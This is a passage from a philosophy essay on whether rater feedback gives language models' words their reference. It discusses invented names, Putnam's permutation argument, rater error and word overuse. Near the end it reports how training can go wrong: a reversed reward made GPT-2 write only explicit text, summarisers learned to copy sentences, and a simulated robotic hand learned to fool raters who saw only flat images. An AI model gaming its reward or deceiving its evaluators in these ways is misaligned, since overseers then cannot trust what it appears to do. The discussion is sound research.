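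However, a general function of accuracy is not enough. "Marion Starlight died in 1794" is accurate only if the name stands for someone who died in 1794, so training for accuracy cannot by itself determine whom the name stands for. An internal state that already had the function of tracking Robespierre might determine this, if it also produced the sentences about Starlight. Researchers could test for this by altering a model so that it gives Robespierre's birthplace as Lyon instead of Arras. If the model then gave Lyon as Starlight's birthplace too, the new name would seem to depend on the state behind the old one. Raters who had helped give that state its function would then have contributed to the reference of a name they never saw. No such state already exists for the row of slashes, so only the general ability could help determine what it stands for.

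The prompt for the guessing game also includes a request for true facts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think a prompt can set a standard of accuracy too. But that standard would come from whoever wrote the prompt, not from raters.

### A thermometer, two teams and a bank

Designers can intend something general without thinking of every case it covers. A very precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that the reading seems to refer to it. The maker intended each reading to stand for the corresponding temperature. Perhaps developers similarly intend everything their model writes to mean something, including names they could not foresee.

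Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining two teams that build the same model. Team A wants to measure how probable sentences are, for use in another application, and Team B wants a chatbot. If the meaning came from designers' intentions, only Team B's model would write meaningfully about Marion Starlight. They find this odd because the models are the same.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler defends design intentions, arguing that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its developers built it to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can likewise display a truth, though it intends nothing. The relevant intention can be remote, as in the bank's messages to the two Samuels, where a standing arrangement between the bank and its customers ensures that each "Samuel" refers to the right man. Wheeler calls this collective intentionality,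 a term borrowed from the philosopher John Searle.

Wheeler could accept that the two teams' models differ. A theatre might put a working movement in a stage clock because the audience likes to hear it tick. It isn't obvious that this clock tells the time, even if an identical one at the railway station does. The objection is also weaker if the relevant intention is less specific. Both teams presumably intended their model to handle words as English speakers do, since otherwise Team A's probabilities would be of little use.

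A more serious difficulty is that these general intentions depend on something that already links words to things. The thermometer's scale assigns a temperature to every number, and the bank has a form for each customer, but nothing had assigned Robespierre to "Marion Starlight". Developers might intend every new name to refer to whatever the model introduces it for, but that identifies Robespierre only if something else determines that the model introduced the name for him.

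### The random prompt and the frog

The person who wrote the prompt seems better placed than the designers, since she asked for a new name for a real person. She does not know whom the model will choose, but she can intend the name to refer to whoever best fits the text. Lederman and Mahowald object that the name would refer to Robespierre even if nobody had this intention. They imagine a program that feeds random words to a model and happens to produce the same prompt. They think that if the model gave the same answer, "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.

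Their own theory makes this less clear. They hold that words drawn at random do not form a meaningful sentence, even if they look like one. On that view, nobody has asked for facts about a real person under a false name, and the answer could just as well be the opening of a novel about someone like Robespierre. A better case for their objection would be one model writing prompts for another. The names in the resulting text would not seem emptier because a program wrote the prompts. But somebody set up the two models for a purpose, so this case still involves human intentions.

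Lederman and Mahowald consider readers the most promising source of meaning for anyone who thinks models have no attitudes. Cappelen and Dever have a theory of this kind, on which we should interpret a text in whatever way gives its readers the most knowledge. It can explain why a sentence formed in the sand by the wind has no meaning, since the wind is too random to give anyone knowledge. But suppose frogs had evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounded to English speakers like "rain". People could learn the next day's weather from it. The theory appears to imply that the croak would have linguistic meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would not.

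One way to exclude the frog but not the model is to require that the sounds or marks belong to a language in use, since the model's sentences consist of English words and the frog is not using English. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp argues that human language gets its meaning partly from what its producers believe and intend and partly from the language itself, while a model's output gets meaning only from the language. But English contained no name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the requirement covers every expression in the text except that name.

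### Intentions of the model's own

Lederman and Mahowald's alternative is that the model itself introduces the name. On a standard theory that they take from Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular individual. GPT-4 would meet this requirement if it intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to whomever "Robespierre" refers to.

Whether it could have such an intention depends on what intentions are. According to interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation gives accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. A friend's desire for coffee predicts that she will buy some, stop after a few cups and perhaps want more tomorrow.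 Atomic physics might be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict her order. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts very little, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants this.

Interpretationists think that language models can meet this standard. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. The model's weights also explain these additions, but it is far easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, supposing that it believes this helps to predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs. They do not require consciousness or any particular inner mechanism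 for belief.

This standard could also count against the proposed intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye stress that models usually choose tokens partly at random, and that each choice constrains the later ones. Perhaps nothing had yet determined that "Starlight" referred to Robespierre when GPT-4 first wrote the name, and the later text gradually narrowed it to him. Someone could test this by restarting the answer many times from just after its first sentence. If Starlight always turned out to be Robespierre, the hypothesis that GPT-4 intended to refer to him would predict the results well. If some answers described Marat and others Danton, it would predict them poorly, at least for the first use of the name.

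Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a concept behind the name as well as successful prediction. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a finding by Feng and Steinhardt that comes close to meeting this requirement. On certain tasks, language models use special vectors to track which attributes belong to which entity. A mechanism like this could link "Marion Starlight" to the Committee and the execution, but linking the name to other things in the passage does not yet connect it to the man.

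Accepting interpretationism would affect much more than invented names. Lederman and Mahowald count meaning as basic, not derived, when it comes directly from an agent, which for them is anything with beliefs, desires and intentions. If GPT-4 is an agent, then even its "Peano" has basic meaning. GPT-4 could still have inherited the name, since Lucy is an agent and she got it from other people. Raters would then be more like Lucy's teachers than like people who give meaning to a thermometer. They might have helped make the model consistent enough to count as an agent. But an unrated twin with the same weights would behave the same way, so interpretationists would have to attribute the same intentions to it.

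Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference is some evidence for attitudes in models. They also have some sympathy for the view that the rest of a model's text has derived meaning but its invented names have none. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, looks for something simpler than an intention. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, a model might have a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, which it gets by processing its input and its own text. This seems more plausible for the row of slashes, which is in the text, than for Robespierre.

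### A description made of old words

Perhaps the new name needs no connection of its own, because a description fixes its referent. Londoners could use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a series of murders in Whitechapel without knowing who he was. "Marion Starlight" might refer to whoever did the things that GPT-4 listed. The words in that list, such as "pamphlet" and "Committee of Public Safety", already had meanings, as did the words in "Zib is the row of slashes under the hull". People who learned "row" and "under" learned to apply them to things that did not exist yet, so a model that inherits such words may inherit enough to single out something new.

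Wheeler already thinks that ChatGPT treats names like descriptions, much as Searle thought people do. On Searle's theory, a name's meaning is a list of descriptions, some of which may count for more than others. Kripke's objections to this theory of ordinary names are weaker when the model has invented the name. A chain of communication connects Lucy's "Peano" to Peano whatever she believes about him, but no chain leads from "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre, so a description has to determine whom the name refers to.

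A description does not always introduce a name for a real person. The same paragraph in a novel might describe an invented revolutionary. In the guessing game, the description introduces a name for a real person because the prompt asks for a new name for someone real. The description reply therefore still seems to need an intention, which the person who wrote the prompt usually has. If no person wrote the prompt, defenders of the reply must say either that the conventions of English are enough or that the model has intentions after all.

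The case refutes the idea that each of a model's names must trace back to someone who used or approved it for the same thing. If feedback had to work that way, it could give meaning only to names that people already use. But people can also pass on general words and the ability to introduce names with them, and the case does not rule this out. Raters need not be the source, however, because the model could have learned both the words and the ability in pretraining.

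Raters may still affect whether the description fits anyone. GPT-4 also wrote that Starlight's pamphlet argued for the rights of the third estate, the commoners of pre-revolutionary France. The Abbé Sieyès wrote the most famous pamphlet on that subject, but he survived the Revolution. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Robespierre probably remains the best fit, but with a few more errors the description might fit someone else better, or nobody well enough. When raters make a model more accurate about Peano, they improve what it writes about him without changing whom the name refers to, but with an invented name, the same improvement could determine whether the name refers to anyone.

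## Raters who use words differently

If raters pass on what they mean, then raters who meant something else by the same words should produce a different model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply a test of this kind to pretraining text. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. If this community had written the training text, and the text had the same statistical properties as ours, a model would plausibly learn exactly the same weights from it and give the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive only to non-semantic features that usually accompany intelligibility, and not to intelligibility itself, as Lederman and Mahowald claim they are.

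This does not fully answer the claim. English* text is intelligible to people who speak English*, and so is what the model writes after training on it, so intelligible text has led to intelligible output, as Lederman and Mahowald's test requires. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from an identical-looking page of English, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies preserve meaning.

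The test also holds fixed the patterns of word use through which meanings would affect a model. People write "cats purr" more often than "cats bark" partly because of what those words mean. If meanings reach a model through such patterns, keeping the patterns the same removes their influence. Similarly, a mercury thermometer's reading would not change with temperature if the mercury's volume were somehow held fixed, but thermometers are still sensitive to temperature, because temperature moves the reading by changing the volume.

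Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that mercury has to expand when it gets warmer, whereas a text could stay the same while its meaning changed. Their argument therefore depends on whether and how a text's meaning could change without the text changing.

### Cats, cherries and quarks

The argument descends from one by Putnam, who argued in 1981 that we could reinterpret the words of a language without changing when any of its sentences are true. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, go through his example, which replaces "cat" and "mat" with the invented words "cat*" and "mat*". If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat*" denotes cherries and "mat*" denotes trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words denote cats and mats. In all other circumstances, Putnam uses quarks to ensure that no cat* is on a mat*. "A cat*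 is on a mat*" is therefore true in the same circumstances as "A cat is on a mat". But in the actual world there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, so the sentence with the invented words is about cherries on trees.

A smaller example shows why this works. Suppose the world contains only a cat called Tibbles and a dog called Rex, and let π be the operation that swaps them. If a name used to refer to r, let it now refer to π(r). If a predicate used to apply to the things in a set E, let it now apply to the things in π(E), which is what E becomes after the swap. Then

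r is in E if and only if π(r) is in π(E),

so every simple sentence is true after the change if it was true before. "Tibbles" now refers to Rex. "Purrs" now applies to Rex too, although he has never made the sound, so "Tibbles purrs" is still true.

Putnam wanted to refute a kind of realism on which a theory could fit every possible observation and still be false. One objection to his argument is that causes fix what words refer to, so "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use it. Putnam replied that this is "just adding more theory", whose words we could also reinterpret. David Lewis answered that the world limits what words can refer to, because most classes of things are arbitrary collections and only a few have boundaries that correspond to real similarities and differences. A class that contains cherries or cats depending on what is happening in an orchard would not be eligible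 as the reference of a word. Putnam eventually rejected his own argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. His example still shows that the truth of whole sentences does not by itself fix what the words in them refer to.

### How a text could stay the same

Suppose English* differs from English in one word, "cat", which its speakers use for dogs. Their text still contains "Cats purr" and "Cats climb trees". If their dogs are like ours, these sentences are false, and so is most of what the community has written about "cats". People who knew their own dogs would have written "Cats bark" instead, and a model trained on their text would have learned different weights.

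The community's text could also match ours because its world is different. If its dogs purred and climbed trees, its speakers could write our sentences truthfully. This is the Twin Earth case with dogs in place of XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen already accept that two models with identical weights can refer to different things in such cases.

Only a change to the meanings of many words at once could leave both the world and the truth of the text unchanged. Abbott and Hauser doubt that Putnam's method could work by changing a single word. It can work for a single sentence, since "Someone is buying a car" and "Someone is selling a car" are true in the same circumstances. But a speaker who swapped the two verbs would soon reveal the mistake by reporting who paid. Changing many words together would prevent such reports from revealing the difference, but it is hard to believe that a community could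 speak the resulting language. Its members would learn "cat" in the presence of cats and say it when they saw cats, but would be talking about cherries. If Lewis is right, no one could mean such things by their words.

Ordinary differences in meaning show up in text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention "boot", which refers to footwear in Canada but can also refer to the back of a car in Britain. British writers therefore write about putting suitcases in boots, and a model can learn from this. So English* gives little support to the claim that meanings make no difference to pretraining, though it does show that they make a difference only through the text.

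### Two groups of raters

The same test works differently if we change only the raters and keep the pretraining text and the animals the same. Suppose two groups of raters tune copies of the same pretrained model. The ordinary raters use English as most people do. The swappers use "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats but use every other word normally. All the raters rate honestly and know which animal barks.

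The prompt is "Which barks, a cat or a dog?", and the model offers "A dog" and "A cat". The ordinary raters prefer "A dog". The swappers have the same animal in mind, but they call it a "cat", so they prefer "A cat".

Suppose that the pretrained model gives "A dog" a probability of 0.90 and "A cat" 0.05, which are odds of 18 to 1, and that DPO moves the logarithm of these odds by 4 towards the answer the raters prefer. This multiplies or divides the odds by e⁴, which is about 55, so the ordinary raters' model ends up with odds of about 980 to 1 for "A dog", and the swappers' model with odds of about 3 to 1 for "A cat". The two models began with the same weights, and both groups of raters live in the same world and have the same beliefs about animals, so the models differ only because the raters meant different things by two words.

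English* could not produce this result, because the text, through which meanings might have affected the model, stays the same. Here the raters' meanings do affect the model, because they compare each answer with what they know about animals. When raters check answers against the world, their ratings depend on what they mean by their words.

The two groups of raters choose differently only on prompts that involve something true of cats and false of dogs, or the reverse. Both groups would approve of "Yes" as the answer to "Do cats have fur?", and they might agree about which of two stories about a cat is funnier.

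Even there, one comparison does not show which word the raters use differently. Raters who use "cat" and "dog" normally but use "bark" for meowing would also prefer "A cat". A question about which animal herds sheep would tell the two groups apart, since these raters would prefer "A dog" and the swappers "A cat".

But no number of comparisons would rule out a change in meaning like the one Putnam described. If raters changed the meanings of all their words together in a way that kept every true sentence true, they would make the same choices as ordinary raters on every factual prompt, and training on those choices would produce the same weights. Ratings, like text, can reveal a change in some words' meanings only if other words keep theirs. Someone who thinks that text leaves reference open because of Putnam's argument should not expect feedback to settle it.

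### What "cat" refers to after the swap

The swappers' model may have learned to say something false about cats, so the example does not show that "cat" refers to dogs in that model. Raters who used both words normally but believed that cats bark would have made the same choice and produced the same weights.

Theories on which a word's reference depends on its history favour this verdict. The model learned "cat" from an enormous number of sentences whose writers used it for cats. On Koch's view, the word would keep that reference because the model has never decided to use it differently. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, cats remain the dominant source of the information that came with the word in training, because ratings add so little. Still, the history of "Madagascar" shows that a word's reference can change without anyone intending it. If the model's users picked up the swappers' habit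 and kept it for a generation, their "cat" would presumably refer to dogs, and so might the model's.

On a theory based on functions, the model's internal states matter. Suppose pretraining had produced a state whose function was to track facts about dogs, and tuning then connected that state to the word "cat". The state would still be about dogs, but the model would now print "cat" for what it represents. This is the best case for saying that the word's meaning has changed. Tuning might instead have taught the model only to answer "A cat" when a question mentions barking.

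Researchers could look for the difference by asking about things the raters never compared, such as which animal pulls sledges and which has retractable claws. If the model swapped the words consistently, that would suggest it had learned their meanings the wrong way round, whereas swapping them only in questions about noise would suggest it had learned a few false claims about cats.

### Correction in place of an intention

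The two groups also suggest how feedback might replace the intention to defer to other speakers, which Kripke required and the man with the aardvark lacked. Lucy intends to use "Peano" as others do, so if she discovers that she has been using it differently, she will change. Similarly, if a model in training began to use "cat" for dogs, ordinary raters would mark its answers down, and training would push it back towards common usage. If common usage had been different, training would have pushed the model towards that usage instead. The model's use of the word therefore depends on other people's use, much as it would if the model intended to follow them.

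Pretraining already corrects some of a model's word use, such as when it predicts "dog" where an author wrote "cat". But during pretraining the model is predicting other people's words, in jokes and novels as well as reference books. Raters respond to sentences the model itself produced, including some that nobody has written before. That is closer to what happens when a child calls a fox a dog and her father corrects her.

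The obvious objection is that correcting something does not give it an intention to stay correct. A gardener can tie a vine to a trellis and cut back every shoot that strays, and the vine will follow the trellis without intending to. Lucy, by contrast, can recognise her use as a mistake and would want to correct it even if nobody rewarded her. Her intention also stays with her, whereas raters no longer correct a model once developers stop training it.

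Someone who thinks correction is enough can reply that training leaves a habit behind. If the habit is only to say "dog" where the raters would, the comparison with the vine seems fair. But a model might also learn to adjust its use of a word to evidence of how other people use it. Researchers could test this with a technical term that a model misuses. In some conversations they would show it several specialists using the term correctly, and in others a single user would merely insist that the model was wrong. A model that defers to a community should give more weight to the specialists. If it changed its usage just as readily for the insistent user, it would seem to have learned to agree with whoever is talking to it.

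Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intentions partly supports this reply. The implicit intentions they require amount to connections from internal representations to behaviour, and need not involve any thought about conforming. They also accept that a speaker can leave the choice of meaning to someone else. In one of their examples, Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats the remark without knowing which kind of bat it is about. What she reports depends on what the earlier speaker meant. They think such cases are rare, but a model that repeats what it has learned may be in a similar position. Their main objection is that a model has no representations of bats or windows for an intention to connect to its words. Correction might supply the connection, but it would answer this objection only if it also helped to produce the representations.

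I think this idea faces another, more serious difficulty. Correction keeps a model in line with its raters, whoever they are, and the swappers correct their model as carefully as the ordinary raters correct theirs. If correction can replace the intention to defer, then the swappers' model defers to the swappers, and its "cat" should come to refer to dogs. Anyone who thinks this model is merely wrong about cats must hold that the word's longer history outweighs the corrections. But then that history was probably enough to settle what "cat" refers to in the ordinary raters' model as well.

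### Liking a word

Feedback can also make a model use a word more often for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Language models overuse words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" in scientific prose. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether raters are part of the cause.

They began with two versions of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. The Base version has had no preference tuning, while the Instruct version has had DPO, instruction tuning and safety training. They gave each version the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had it write continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9.

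Instruct wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward scored these versions by how heavily they used the words that Instruct favours, then formed 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of about the same length. They left out versions containing the best-known of these words, such as "delve", because people had become wary of them. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa, to resemble the workers whom technology companies often hire. After careless responses were removed, 4,039 choices remained, and participants chose the high-scoring version in 52.4% of them.

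Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences among participants and among pairs, estimates the preference at 0.524. The standard error implied by its figures is about 0.016, which puts an even split only 1.5 standard errors away, so the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Unexpectedly, when the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", the word that Instruct had increased most, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Perhaps they had started to notice that word too.

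A slight preference could nevertheless have a considerable effect. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference in score of

log(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096.

If training reached its ideal result, it would multiply the odds of the preferred version by exp(0.096 / 0.1), or about 2.6, with β = 0.1, and by about 120 with β = 0.02. So a bias too small for raters to notice in themselves could become obvious in a model.

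Ratings may not be the main source of such habits, however. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". One model, OLMo 3.1 32B, has public versions from each stage of training. The pretrained version never chose the word in 199 answers. After instruction tuning, which trains the model on example responses, it chose the word 14% of the time. DPO then reduced this to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. This result is a reason to reconsider instruction tuning, which Juzek and Ward had discounted as a likely cause of overuse, although picking a word is not much like writing an abstract.

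OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer case of a reward spreading a word. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, and the habit then spread to answers without that personality. Goblins don't exist, so no fact about them can have influenced the reward.

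A rater's liking for "nuanced" depends partly on its meaning, since she would probably like the word less if she thought it meant "careless". But her choice need not depend on whether the research she is reading about is nuanced. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. The swappers' choice of "A cat", by contrast, depended both on what they meant by "cat" and on which animal barks.

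A popular explanation for why models overuse "delve" is that the word is more common in the English of the people who give feedback, such as Nigerian English. The journalist Alex Hern suggested this in 2024, and it is still a conjecture. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched the International Corpus of English for 21 overused words and found no sign that they are especially common in any variety. The search could easily have missed a difference, since most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus and "delve" was rare. In biomedical abstracts from 2020, for instance, it appeared 0.58 times per million words. Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts, and the participants tended to reject those with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated it with AI. Even if Hern is right, the raters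 passed on how often they use "delve" rather than a different meaning, since people in Lagos and London mean the same thing by it.

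## Raters who are wrong

The swappers knew their animals but used two words in an unusual way. Raters who use every word normally can still get the facts wrong or fail to check them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists many reasons for this. Employers often pay per example, which gives raters an incentive to hurry. Raters share common misconceptions, and some may pass the work on to a chatbot. In one study the paper cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

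If a model's words are connected to things through what raters know, some kinds of rater mistakes threaten that connection much more than others.

### Four raters and one wrong click

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and the model gives two answers, "Ljubljana", which is correct, and "Bratislava", which is the capital of Slovakia. Four raters choose "Bratislava". The first misremembers a geography lesson. The second spent a year in Bratislava but has since confused the two countries, and remembers the city as Slovenian. The third is in a hurry and clicks without reading. The fourth prefers "Bratislava" because it is longer and sounds more confident, qualities that most of her colleagues also prefer.

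The file records the same click four times. But the rater who misremembers her lesson has a false belief about Slovenia, which she could not have unless her word "Slovenia" referred to it. Lucy was likewise wrong about Peano. A false belief about a thing requires a connection to that thing, so having one cannot break the connection.

It is harder to say whether the rater who lived in Bratislava is thinking about Slovenia or Slovakia. She learned the word "Slovenia" from people who used it for Slovenia, but much of what she associates with it comes from Slovakia. The hurried rater's click depends on neither country. The rater who likes confident answers is responding to their tone, which is real but unrelated to Slovenia, and she will respond to it again when the question is about medicines or frying oil.

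### How much error the signal survives

Suppose that 90% of ratings would favour "Ljubljana" if every rater clicked as she meant to, and that random slips reverse a fraction e of them. The share that still favours "Ljubljana" is

0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e.

If slips reverse a quarter of the ratings, this comes to 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each share into a difference between the two answers' scores:

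| Ratings reversed | Share favouring "Ljubljana" | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| One quarter | 70% | 0.85 |
| One half | 50% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 30% | −0.85 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

Reversing a quarter of the ratings weakens the signal but doesn't change which answer it favours. The lead over an even split falls from 40 percentage points to 20, so a developer needs about four times as many ratings to be equally sure that the lead is real. Reversing half the ratings removes the signal, and reversing more than half would make training favour "Bratislava".

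Carelessness alone cannot raise the error rate above one half. A rater who clicks at random still picks the answer she would have preferred half the time, so raters would have to click at random on half the comparisons to reverse a quarter of the ratings. If every rater clicked at random on every comparison, the model would learn nothing. It would learn the opposite of the truth only if the raters' errors tended in the same direction.

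Suppose 101 people judge the same pair, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But suppose 60% of the population shares a misconception about the question, and 101 people from that population judge the pair honestly. The majority will then be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

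When only one rater judges each comparison, as with most of InstructGPT's, only the reward model can average out raters' errors. A random error, such as a mistake about Slovenia, weakens the signal but has little effect, because comparisons about other countries don't repeat it. An error that raters share, such as a preference for confident answers, appears in comparisons on every subject. The reward model can learn it as a general rule, which would change what training rewards.

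### What happened to "Madagascar"

The rater who merged Slovenia and Slovakia made the kind of mistake that can change what a name refers to. A similar mistake lies behind "Madagascar", Evans's example from 1973. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells a slightly simplified version of how the name moved from the African mainland to the island. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but he somehow came to believe that Madagascar was an island. Mapmakers who relied on his *Travels* drew a large island off East Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500, a Portuguese captain called Diogo Dias strayed off course, came upon a large island roughly where the map showed one, and took it to be Madagascar. (Dias's crew actually called it Saint Lawrence at first. Burgess's *Madagascar revisited* (2014) puts the decisive change in the sixteenth century.)

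An error does not always change what a name refers to. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen his proof from a man called Schmidt. Most people know Gödel only as the man who found the proof, and in this story that description fits Schmidt, yet they are still talking about Gödel. Burgess explains why this case differs from Madagascar by distinguishing *de re* beliefs, which are about a particular thing, from *de dicto* beliefs, which are about whatever fits a description. Sailors looking at the island had that particular island in mind when they said "Madagascar", but people who credit Gödel with the proof do not have Schmidt in mind. The rater who misremembers her lesson resembles the people who are wrong about Gödel, while the rater who remembers the trams of Bratislava resembles Dias.

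### What it would take for ratings to move a name

The University of Washington's *Evans*, a set of course notes on Evans's paper, describes the example he used to show when a name's reference changes along with the dominant source of people's information. A young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves town. Fifty years later a stranger arrives and lives as a hermit, and the town's elders mistake him for Turnip. Younger people pick up the name from the elders, who eventually die. If the elders passed on nothing about the original Turnip, the hermit becomes the dominant source of people's information about "Turnip", and the name comes to refer to him. If they passed on a great deal, the name may still refer to the man who left, and the younger people would accept that the hermit isn't Turnip once they knew the facts.

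A pretrained model's training text contains far more about Slovenia than ratings add. Raters who confuse Slovenia with Slovakia might therefore get a model to say that Bratislava is the capital of Slovenia, but on Evans's account the name would still refer to Slovenia and the statement would be false. Raters could more easily change what a hamlet's name refers to if the pretraining text mentioned the hamlet only twice and many raters mistook a different hamlet for it.

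Michael Devitt gives another account, on which what a name refers to depends partly on the thoughts that cause people to use it. Each time someone says "Madagascar" because she is looking at the island, she helps shift the name's reference away from the mainland, and enough such uses will eventually change it. A rater who clicks on an answer has not said anything, so it's unclear whether her click contributes to such a shift. Her memories of Bratislava could affect what the name refers to only through the sentences that the model goes on to write.

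Michaelson objects that Devitt's account requires a complicated weighing of old uses against new ones, and proposes looking at what happens afterwards. If people come to use a name routinely to coordinate their thoughts and actions on some object, then the use that started this practice was an unintended naming. Otherwise, it was only a mistake. Dias's first use of "Madagascar" may have belonged to both the old practice and the new one. Applied to ratings, this would mean that confused raters had changed what the name refers to only if people took up the model's usage, for example by asking for rooms in Slovenia when booking hotels in Bratislava. The raters' clicks and the model's weights would not be enough to settle the question.

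### A reward with its sign reversed

An accident at OpenAI shows what happens when every rating is reversed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on choices by raters hired through Scale AI. In one task, raters read a passage from a novel with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy". People often disagreed about which one that was. Two of the researchers made the same choice about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a hired rater only about 40%, compared with 25% for random choice. Even so, after tuning on 5,000 choices, the model wrote continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

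During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever the reward model scored lowest. The bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Reversing the reward alone would usually lead to gibberish, but the two reversals together kept the text fluent. The researchers had told raters to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

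The raters had made no mistake, but the bug had the same effect as reversing every rating, as in the last row of the table. There is no obvious reason why the model's words would have stopped referring, since GPT-2 had learned them from text before anyone rated anything, and the bug did not change that history. If its word "bedroom" stood for bedrooms before the run, it presumably still did afterwards. The model must also have been sensitive to what the raters disliked, or it could not have produced such text so consistently.

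However, the raters disliked a feature of the text, and they were judging mood in fiction, not truth. A better test for reference is to imagine the same bug in the training of a model whose raters judge accuracy. When the model is asked whether Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia, the raters prefer "Yes", but training makes "No" more likely. A model that learns to answer every yes-or-no question wrongly needs the same information as one that learns to answer them all correctly. A student who gets a hundred true-or-false questions wrong out of a hundred has not been guessing, because guessing would get about fifty right.

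On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, training would have kept states in the reversed model because they carried information about which answers were true, even though the model used that information to avoid giving those answers. The states would be about Ljubljana, much as a liar's beliefs are about the thing he lies about. The reversed model could also be described as telling the truth in a language where "no" means yes, but "Ljubljana" and "Slovenia" stand for the same places on either description.

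This argument is weaker for open questions. A model asked for a country's capital could name one of the world's nearly two hundred capitals at random and be wrong more than 99% of the time, without tracking the truth. And OpenAI's reversed model kept writing one kind of text that raters hated, rather than a gloomy counterpart of each happy continuation. A model with a reversed reward for accuracy might likewise answer every question with the same absurd statement, as far as the penalty for unusual text allowed. To show that a model tracks the truth, its reliably false answers must be to questions that it would be unlikely to keep getting wrong by luck.

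### Summaries that copied

In the same project, Ziegler and colleagues tuned models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using about 60,000 ratings for each. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% of those in the news summaries. Copying made most of the summaries accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement in them. The researchers checked thirty summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with six of each from the original model. Raters also preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

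Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, so training may have reinforced copying because copied sentences were accurate. But that does not explain why raters so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The second is that some raters mainly checked whether the sentences came from the article, a quick way to judge accuracy that requires little understanding of it.

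If raters checked for copying, most of their verdicts about accuracy were still right, although they were responding to something else, like the frog that snaps at small dark things. On the function view, only accuracy would give the model's states the job of tracking what an article reports, while a check for copying would give them the job of tracking which sentences appear in it. Researchers could test which one raters respond to by offering them an accurate paraphrase alongside a sentence copied word for word but misleading out of context.

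On Lederman and Mahowald's account, by contrast, a name in a copied sentence still refers to what it did in the original, as it would on a photocopy, no matter what the raters liked about the sentence.

### Models that learned to persuade

A model can also learn to produce answers that raters misjudge. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used ratings from people who saw only flat images to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked like grasping to the raters.

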